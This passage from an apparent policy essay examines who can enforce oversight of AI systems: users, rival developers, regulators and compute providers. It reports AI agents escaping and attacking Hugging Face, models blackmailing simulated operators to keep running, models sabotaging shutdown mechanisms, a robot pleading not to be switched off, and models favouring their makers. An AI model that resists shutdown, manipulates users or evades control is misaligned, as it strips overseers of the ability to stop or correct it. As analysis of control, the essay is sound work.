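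Some people at OpenAI did think GPT-4o was unsafe. A member of its technical staff who posts as roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, and #keep4o users objected to it too. About 8 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about this or similar changes to how the model behaved. The percentage is approximate because Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts. It still suggests that many of GPT-4o's defenders would have opposed a safety ruling as strongly as they opposed a product decision.

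### The ChatGPT boycott

Two weeks after GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI angered users again by announcing a deal with the Defense Department on February 28, 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models without restrictions. The deal was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI said it had secured the safeguards that Anthropic wanted, but many users still deleted the ChatGPT app.

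The best-known figures come from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that Americans deleted ChatGPT about four times as often that Saturday as on the day before. One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, up from 124th a month earlier.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but part of that was probably the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work. Compared with the previous week, the fall was 2 percent. Worldwide, daily users rose on Monday.

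ChatGPT was back in first place on the App Store by March 9, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026), and 9to5Mac called the backlash short-lived. But the App Store ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so it is a poor measure of a boycott. Uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, after ChatGPT had regained first place, at about three times their usual level, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

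It is hard to say how much of this was punishment. ChatGPT's share of daily US users had already fallen from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in January 2026, according to an estimate cited by 9to5Mac. Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reported a caution from Similarweb, which also tracks app use, that Claude's surge might not be purely political. Anthropic had recently run a Super Bowl advertisement and released new tools that were bringing in subscribers. The political motives were also mixed. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that some people leaving ChatGPT pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a group supporting President Trump.

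The boycott probably sped up a shift that had already begun. In March, Claude's share of daily users among the seven biggest chatbot apps rose from about 4 percent to 10 percent, while ChatGPT's fell for the fourth month in a row, to 38.7 percent, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Anthropic kept its gains, and by late June it had 75 percent more paying US consumers than in January, according to credit card data reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). OpenAI's losses are less clear. Credit card data showed it still adding paying subscribers rapidly in late March, according to Business Ghana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*, and ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*.

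In a market growing this fast, users seem better able to reward one developer than to punish another. Those rewards could still help overseers. Anthropic kept a restriction on its own models at considerable cost, and new customers offset some of that cost. But they knew about the restriction only because Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was front-page news.

### What users can withhold

At ChatGPT's standard price of $20 a month, about 830,000 subscribers would have to leave for a full year to cost OpenAI $200 million in revenue, the most the military contract could be worth. QuitGPT, the group organising the boycott, claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4 noted that this included people who had pledged to stop using the app or had shared news of the boycott online. Losing free users puts little financial pressure on a developer, since it saves the computing power they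 were using. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* judged the boycott's effect on OpenAI's business negligible.

Users have much less leverage when the company has more money at stake. If an overseer ordered OpenAI to withdraw its main model, the company could lose billions by obeying. Several million paying customers would have to be ready to leave before defying the order cost it as much.

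Consumers can at least leave easily. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that they increasingly use more than one chatbot, and around the time of the boycott Anthropic released a feature that lets people import saved memories from another service. People who already have an alternative seem to leave more often. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still subscribed, compared with 72.5 percent of those who had also paid for Claude. This does not prove that having Claude made them leave, since people who pay for two chatbots probably compare them more closely.

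A business customer can withhold far more money, but it may have built its software and working routines around one model. OpenAI seems to recognise this problem, as its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organisations older models for a limited time while they adapt. A company that needs months to change models cannot punish a developer quickly, and its managers would have to explain to their own customers why the service got worse. Large buyers could threaten to leave before anything went wrong if they kept a second supplier ready and had contracts that let them leave when the developer ignores its own safety committee.

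The *free-rider problem* affects both businesses and consumers. Suppose a million departures would force a developer to obey an order, each user would value that at $100, and switching would cost each of them $30 in time and nuisance. If a million people left, all of them would be better off. But no single departure is likely to decide the outcome, so each user does better to stay and let the others leave. Some people will leave on principle whatever the others do, which is presumably why boycotts happen at all, but they have to keep choosing principle over convenience every day after the story has left the news.

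GPT-4o's defenders had less trouble with this. Posting took little effort, and they wanted back something they had used every day. They also had few alternatives. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an organisation, and "voice", staying and complaining. People who thought of GPT-4o as a particular companion could not find it at another company, so they complained. Only 2.3 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

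Users also quickly notice oversight decisions that take something away from them, but they learn that a developer has defied a decision only if somebody tells them. They noticed GPT-4o's removal within hours. If OpenAI's safety staff had ordered the removal and management had ignored them, users would have noticed nothing, because the model would still have been there. Users are therefore more likely to oppose overseers than to support them, even if most users want AI to be safe.

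Canceling subscriptions has even less effect on an AI system that is defying oversight, because only the company loses revenue. If the system is running on the developer's own servers, the cancellations might even free up processors for it. Users can affect the system only by giving the company a reason to stop it, which takes too long during an escape.

### Stated support and action

Telling a pollster that humans should stay in control of AI requires no sacrifice, and the polls about American courts have the same weakness. A more useful poll on AI oversight would name the model that respondents use most and ask whether they would do without it for a month if its developer's safety staff ordered a shutdown. It could then ask what they would do if the developer refused to obey. The answers would still be promises, but they would at least involve a sacrifice. Epoch AI's poll of American adults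 asked about their use of AI, which helps estimate how many people would switch models but not how many would support overseers.

An experiment on petitions suggests why more support does not necessarily mean more action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to some British adults about causes such as nuclear disarmament, while others talked about an unrelated subject. They then invited everyone to sign a real petition with their name and email address. In two studies with 14,779 participants in total, the persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

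The conversations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05). Supplying facts changed people's opinions, while signatures came mostly from people who had already agreed and only needed prompting. A campaign to support an overseer, or to save a model, might therefore do better to organise existing sympathisers than to convert sceptics. However, giving up a chatbot is a much bigger request than signing a petition, which takes a minute or two.

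### A robot that asked to stay on

Users can also end up acting on the AI system's behalf. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its retirement. Lai and Wu examined posts, not private conversations, so they cannot tell whether GPT-4o ever encouraged the campaign. The campaign may have arisen without any encouragement, since people can come to defend a model simply because they enjoy talking to it.

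*Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann et al., 2018) tested how people respond when a robot asks not to be switched off. In a laboratory, 89 people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They planned a week of activities with it and played a question game, while a researcher in another room secretly controlled the robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch Nao off if they liked. With about half of them, Nao said it was scared and begged them not to.

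The researchers excluded four people because of technical faults, leaving 85. When the robot objected, 13 of 43 people left it on. When it stayed silent, only 1 of 42 did. Those who switched it off despite its objection hesitated for about ten seconds on average, compared with five for the silent robot. Of the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike beforehand did not significantly affect whether people switched it off.

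This is good evidence that a scripted plea can work on some people, but weaker evidence about a real shutdown. Nobody had ordered the participants to switch the robot off, and leaving it on harmed no one. Three said they left it on simply because they thought the choice was theirs. Even so, 70 percent of those who heard the plea switched it off. An engineer shutting down a dangerous system would have a much better reason. On the other hand, the participants had known Nao for ten minutes, while some of GPT-4o's users had talked to it for over a year.

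### How persuasive the models are

Modern models can also change people's political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with fewer than 9 for an older version of about the same size. The paper attributes the difference to the later stages of training, which means a developer can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it bigger. Where training or instructions made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

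A newer paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Their advantage came from making more claims in each conversation, and it disappeared when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. In another test, models raised over three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was gone within five months.

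None of these experiments measured loyalty to a defiant system. The models argued for public policies and charities that the researchers had chosen, not for their own survival. The participants were paid volunteers, and nobody asked them to disobey an employer or help an AI system evade an order. Changing someone's view of a policy by 12 points is very different from persuading that person to hide a password. But a system trying to keep running could concentrate on the few people who decide whether to shut it down, rather than the public. Those people may talk to it every day, which would give the effect less time to fade.

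Models also influence what users think of the companies that make them. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI described their own companies' controversies more favourably than other models did, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear bias. In one of the most extreme answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 advised a user not to boycott OpenAI over a story about one of its models inventing medical applicants' grades. The bias was small on average, and Finke and Casper could not tell whether the companies had intended it. It could still matter in a boycott, because users may well ask ChatGPT whether they should leave it.

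A developer withdrawing a model has one advantage over it, because the withdrawal also ends the model's conversations with its users. Posts under #keep4o peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February and then gradually declined.

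## Rival developers: the 2026 proposals to slow down together

Users rarely find out that a developer has ignored its own safety staff. A rival developer is more likely to notice, because its researchers know how such models fail and can test a competitor's products as soon as they go on sale. It also has a reason to expose the competitor, whose customers might switch. But a company that halts a profitable model has to expect its rivals to use the chance to overtake it, and in 2026 people at several leading developers said publicly that they could not safely slow down alone.

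### The July statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools ..." automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next models. The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own.

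A copy of the list saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. The anonymity is odd, since their bosses were signing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped with the wording. By July 30 there were 1,293 signatories and the number was still rising, according to Notebookcheck.

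John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The statement did not commit them to that.

### Amodei's three steps

By early September the tone had become more urgent. In a post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the "idea of racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once people grasp the stakes.

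On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace outright. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done little damage only because they were not more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. By pacing he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had, not that training should halt.

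| | July statement | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| What it asks for | US support for international work on ways to slow AI development | Evaluators inside each company; common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies; an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments |
| Who endorsed it | 1,293 employees by July 30 | The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, on the same day |
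| What was binding | Nothing | Nothing in law; Anthropic publicly promised to admit evaluators |
| What followed | A voluntary White House accord | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no announced joint limit on pace |

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right", and that Altman told his staff OpenAI was considering slowing down. Less than two weeks later, Hof noted, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the Chinese company Xiaomi had all released new models. Amodei's competitors had so far given up very little by agreeing with him. The releases did not break any promise, though, since the companies must have been preparing the models for months and the essay did not rule out releases.

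OpenAI paused training for six days in late September after its agents had escaped again. It made the decision alone, and none of its rivals announced a matching pause. The White House accord came four days into the pause. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves the policing to the companies.

The only step the companies have clearly taken is the one each could take alone. It is still useful, because no company can hold a rival to a promise that nobody can check.

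### How rivals have checked each other

OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested the safety of each other's public models in the early summer of 2025. Each company ran its own tests, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August.

Anthropic found that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including simulated requests about biological weapons. All the models from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to keep running. OpenAI found that the Claude 4 models were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but were easier to jailbreak than o3. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude 4 models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, which avoided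 many errors but made the models less useful.

Competitors can evidently find and publish embarrassing faults in each other's models without a quarrel. But both companies had agreed to the tests, the models were already on sale, and nobody had promised to withdraw a model that did badly. Tests of public models would also not have covered the unreleased research model involved in the July 2026 attack.

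That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but said it would keep access open for safety testing. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. A developer can therefore withhold access to its model from a rival, but Anthropic did so to protect its business rather than to enforce an oversight decision.

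The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives developers a more regular way to communicate. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help identify whose agent had escaped, because if one developer described the agent's behavior, the others could search their own systems for it. But a company can share only what it has noticed, and in July 2026 OpenAI had not noticed that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

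Some developers' safety rules also depend on what their rivals do. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The promise to delay does not apply if they think a competitor is level with Anthropic, so two evenly matched companies could both follow this rule without either delaying development.

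Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a harsher clause that lets the company relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the closest either policy comes to a penalty, but using it would make OpenAI less careful too.

### Halting as a repeated game

Game theory commonly models a promise to behave well as long as a competitor does as a *repeated game*, in which the same players face the same choice again and again. Suppose two companies run systems that sometimes defy their overseers. In each period, a company either halts its defiant system or keeps it running. If both halt, each earns 3. If only one halts, the other earns 5, because it wins customers and gets ahead. Once cooperation has collapsed, both keep their systems running and each earns 1, because accidents and mistrust hurt them both. If they played only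 once, each would be tempted to keep its system running.

Suppose each company halts until it catches the other still running, and then never halts again. Whether this rule keeps both companies halting depends on how much they value future earnings. The *discount factor*, *d*, is the value today of earning 1 in the next period. With *d* = 0.8, a company values earnings in the next period at 80 percent of the same earnings now.

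Take certain detection first. A company that runs on once gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately. From the next period on it earns 1 instead of 3, so it loses 2 every period. Valued today, those losses come to 2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ and so on, which adds up to 2*d* / (1 − *d*). Halting is at least as good as running on when

2 ≤ 2*d* / (1 − *d*)

This simplifies to 1 − *d* ≤ *d*, so cooperation holds if *d* is at least 0.5.

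Suppose instead that the rival discovers a lapse with chance *p* in each period, and that *d* is 0.8. The future losses are now worth 2 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 8, but the company suffers them only if the rival finds out. Halting is at least as good when

2 ≤ *p* × 8

so *p* has to be at least 0.25. A company that gets away with one lapse faces exactly the same choice in the next period, so a long run of lapses pays no better than a single one. This is the deterrence inequality again, with a gain *b* of 2, a loss *s* of 8 and a rival that always retaliates (*q* = 1).

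If a period is three months, a chance of one in four means that a lapse comes to light after a year on average, which does not sound demanding. Anthropic's overlooked incident of January 2026 surfaced after about seven months. But Anthropic found it in its own records, which its rivals cannot search, and nobody can count the lapses that are still hidden. Evaluators inside the companies should raise *p* more than anything a competitor could do from outside.

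### What the model leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If continuing to run a system while a rival halts were worth 9 instead of 5, *p* would have to be at least 0.75. If it were worth more than 11, even certain detection would not be enough. This matters a great deal if AI is starting to speed up AI research, because a few months' lead might then be worth more than all later periods combined. A company that expected to win outright would have no reason to fear what its rivals did afterwards. However, the model leaves out the damage a defiant system might do to the company running it, which would make continuing less attractive.

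Retaliation also hurts the company that retaliates, which earns 1 per period instead of 3, so it may prefer to accept an apology. If a company expected its rival to carry out the threat only half the time, *p* would have to double to 0.5. Cooperation could also collapse by mistake. If there were a 5 percent chance in each period that one company wrongly accused the other, cooperation would last 20 periods on average, even if neither cheated.

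The rule's worst feature is its penalty. Leaving defiant systems running would punish the public along with the competitor. A rival could impose safer penalties by publishing its evidence, reporting it to a regulator, or recruiting the competitor's unhappy safety researchers. These would probably reduce the competitor's payoff by less than the 2 per period in the model, so they would work only against smaller temptations or with better detection.

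The AI system is not a player in this game, which assumes that a company that decides to halt its system succeeds. A rival cannot switch off a defiant system on another company's servers, so it can help only indirectly. If it credibly promises not to exploit a pause, the developer has one less reason to put off stopping its own agent.

### Competition law

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly closely resembles a cartel. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the essay and the approving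 replies that the other three companies' leaders posted the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also cite the July statement.

Three of the four companies released new models within days of the lawsuit, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they slowed down. But the legal theory could be a serious problem for any arrangement like the repeated game. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask the government for rules. American courts do not usually treat similar behaviour as a conspiracy without evidence of an agreement, so two companies could in principle each publish a policy of halting and watch what the other did. Even that would be risky if a court decided that a public proposal and a few public replies amounted to an agreement.

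A safety purpose may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Most of the experts opposed a special exemption for AI companies but wanted guidance from the authorities. One suggestion was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan.

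Amodei had asked only for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. Companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission,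 doubted the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a law that let the four companies agree on how fast to improve their models would also let them agree to compete less, and smaller developers would have to accept whatever standards they chose. But the companies could support an oversight decision with a much narrower agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would tie each pause to a test. If a model turned out to have dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. Outsiders could examine what triggered the pause, and it would end once the precautions were in place, so such an agreement should be easier to defend in court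 than a general limit on progress. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models, so the companies would hardly need to talk to each other. METR, which now has staff inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be an obvious candidate.

### Developers outside the agreement

Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries, and he wants it to preserve the United States' lead. That limits how long any general slowdown could last. If the American companies were a year ahead of everyone else, they could slow down for several months without losing their lead, but not for several years. The Trump administration, which sees AI as a race with China, is unlikely to help them slow down.

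Outsiders also make cooperation harder among the companies that take part. Suppose that a third developer takes some of their customers whenever they halt, so that halting together earns them 2 each instead of 3. The gain from running on rises from 2 to 3, and the loss once cooperation collapses falls from 2 per period to 1. With *d* at 0.8, that loss is worth 4 today, so *p* has to be at least 0.75, three times the minimum without the outsider.

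The risk that competitors will gain ground is a strong objection to slowing the whole industry, but a weaker one to halting a defiant system. OpenAI took ten days to shut down the family of models behind the July attack, and a competitor in China or a start-up in California could not have gained much in that time. The objection would be stronger if the fault were in every recent model and took a year to repair.

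### Two companies with the same problem

Rivals may also have reasons to protect each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing share sales, and investors frightened by an AI escape at one might start asking questions about the other. Each company may therefore prefer that neither says much. Repeated dealings between rivals support silence as easily as halting, since a company that knows about a competitor's incidents can threaten to answer any disclosure with one of its own.

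Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in a good position to accuse the other. Congressman Gottheimer cited escapes by both companies' models when he called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that every major developer had the same problem. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had had incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face but less severe, and that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. His candor probably made the essay easier for Altman to endorse, but it also meant that the competitor best able to explain what OpenAI had done wrong chose not to press the point.

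OpenAI and Anthropic may be more willing to accept common rules because agents from both companies escaped. If only OpenAI's had, Anthropic could have used that to win customers, and OpenAI would have had good reason to resist rules that seemed designed for it. As it is, neither can expect to win a long public fight about whose models are worse. Common rules would bind both, and each could show its customers that it was following them. The European Commission's plan to investigate both companies gives them another reason to want one clear standard.

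Some of what happened in 2026 fits this. Anthropic searched its own records soon after OpenAI's disclosure, and both companies later let in outside evaluators. But two companies with the same weaknesses may agree on rules that are lenient about those weaknesses, and they may want a common rule without being willing to punish each other for breaking it. Their shared interest also may not last. If one company learned to contain its agents long before the other did, it would again have more to gain from the next escape by its competitor's agents than from a rule that covered both.

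## How the candidates compare and whether they could act together

In 2025 or 2026, every candidate enforcer either used its power over AI or had an obvious chance to. Most of those that acted were enforcing their own decisions.

| Candidate and case | What it knew | What acting would cost it | What it did, and how fast | Who could capture it | Whose decision it enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
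| Developer (OpenAI, July 2026) | Had the full records but missed the warnings | Sales, and ground to rivals | Shut down a family of models in ten days | Its managers and investors | Its own |
| Independent evaluator (METR, 2026) | What developers let it read | Its access | Published a critical review after 97 days | The developers it depends on | Nobody's |
| National government (US, June 2026) | What companies told it | A supplier its agencies use | Got two models taken offline within five hours | Its suppliers, or leaders with a grudge | Its own |
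| Regulator (California, 2026) | What OpenAI disclosed | Little beyond a long court case | Sued after four months | Lobbyists, and whoever holds the facts | OpenAI's own safety rules, in part |
| Compute provider (Microsoft, 2025) | Billing records, not file contents | Little then, far more with a large AI developer | Disabled some services after seven weeks | Developers it has invested in | Its own terms of service |
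| Users (GPT-4o, 2025) | That the model had gone | Little, since posting is easy | Got the model back in a day | The developer, or the model | Nobody's: they reversed a withdrawal |
| Rival developers (2025–26) | Faults in each other's public models | Ground to everyone else | Tested each other's models, but announced no joint pause | Each other | Nobody's |

The candidates rarely combined speed with knowledge. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline in an afternoon, based on a report it had barely checked. METR understood Anthropic's safeguards far better than most officials could, but it needed three months and could only publish its findings. OpenAI had the records and the ability to stop the tests, but its staff let them continue for about three weeks after the June alert.

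No outsider enforced someone else's order to stop an AI system. California came closest, by suing OpenAI for allegedly ignoring its own rules. There may have been few such orders to enforce, or few that outsiders heard about. If a safety team had asked a cloud provider to suspend an agent and the provider had agreed, neither would have had much reason to announce it.

### What stopped 241 harmful systems

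A few well-documented cases cannot show how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, or who usually does. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each read the reports on 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. For each incident, they judged whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and what could have. AI was incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213 to analyze.

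The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most incidents involved no stop at all, so two coders guessing in the right proportions would have agreed about 63 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by asking how much of the distance between luck and perfect agreement the coders covered:

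(0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46

The two models agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 percent of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez settled some of the disagreements personally and the rest with rules fixed in advance, which resolved the remaining doubtful cases against the paper's argument. A recheck of 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed changed five of them, so two models can independently make the same mistake.

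The main result holds despite all this. Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents (80 percent), and the share is 83 percent among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout. This is weaker evidence about AI systems in general, because a stop that prevents harm seldom makes the news or the database.

Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its release. Agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers imposed 34. Only 32 came from cut-offs built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch.

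Public bodies therefore made 99 of the stops, more than private owners did. That is a better record than California's lawsuit or the EU's slow start would suggest. But many of these systems were easier to stop than an AI agent. For example, when the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after its software had contributed to two fatal crashes, anyone could see whether the planes were still flying.

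Users, evaluators and rivals have no category of their own. They can stop a system only by persuading someone who controls it. Some of the 76 private decisions may have started with their complaints.

The definition of a stop is also a little hard to follow. It was supposed to exclude withdrawals made after the harm was complete. When a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and went back to its patrol, the incident counts as unstopped, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian counts as a stop.

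### Why nothing stopped the other 972

Stopping the AI system was possible, at least in principle, in all 972 incidents. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, something needed to stop it was missing. Perez classified what was missing as legal or institutional in 506 of these incidents and as technical in 126.

COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, is an example of a typical legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and it would have been easy to switch off. But the courts that heard challenges let its use continue, and no other institution was responsible for reviewing it.

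The size of the legal share depends heavily on one coding rule. Both models were instructed to treat deepfakes and similar content spreading on platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing is a duty to take it down. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 were technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 percent to 28 percent. That assumption is extreme, because platforms can delete a deepfake once somebody reports it, though they cannot reliably screen for such content beforehand.

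The pattern reverses for autonomous systems, which include self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as AI agents. The missing means of stopping them was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. A car or robot can do damage in seconds, before a regulator or anyone else could use legal authority to stop it. In 2016, the cameras of a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the car drove under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver.

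But the published figures complicate this. The database has 120 incidents with autonomous systems, of which 38 were stopped. Of the other 82, 35 had no means of stopping the system, which leaves 47 in which somebody had a way to stop it and did not use it. The true number may be lower, because doubtful cases were counted in this group. Still, it suggests that prompt use of existing technology would have helped in more cases than better technology. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff also had a way to stop a system and did not use it promptly.

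Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, and neither closely resembles an agent defying a shutdown order. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting remarks about South African politics into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempts to correct it.

This is weak evidence about newer agents. The median incident dates from 2024, and the data end in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the systems were tools such as image generators, which had no plan to protect and no way to protect one. But in experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs so that they could finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate test built from realistic, harmless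 situations, models resisted shutdown in only about 16 percent of cases. So models can resist shutdown, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they do so in ordinary use.

### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent has several parts, which often run in different places. The model only produces text, such as a request to send an email. An ordinary program reads the request and sends the email, often from a different company's server. Revoking that program's password therefore stops the emails whatever the model writes. But a running agent has at least six places where somebody could intervene, as Perez sets out, and they belong to different people.

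| Place | What a halt there does | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends new output | Instructions it has already issued | The developer |
| Connections to tools and services | Takes away one tool | The program, which may retry or find another tool | The company using the agent |
| The server running the program | Stops the program | A new copy of the program elsewhere | That company or its cloud provider |
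| The servers running the model | Stops the model answering | The program, with requests still outstanding | The developer |
| The processors | Denies computing power | Work on chips already sold, since export controls cover purchases, not use | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Stops everything on site | Effects elsewhere, possibly without the logs needed to trace them | The utility or data centre |

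Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to buy parts, and the agent starts ordering far too many. The developer stops the model at noon, but the agent's program keeps working through its list of orders. The manufacturer cancels the program's login at its main supplier, so the program sends the remaining orders by email. The cloud provider then shuts down the server, but an automatic backup restarts the program on another one. After the program finally stops, the morning's orders are still on their way, and someone has to call the suppliers.

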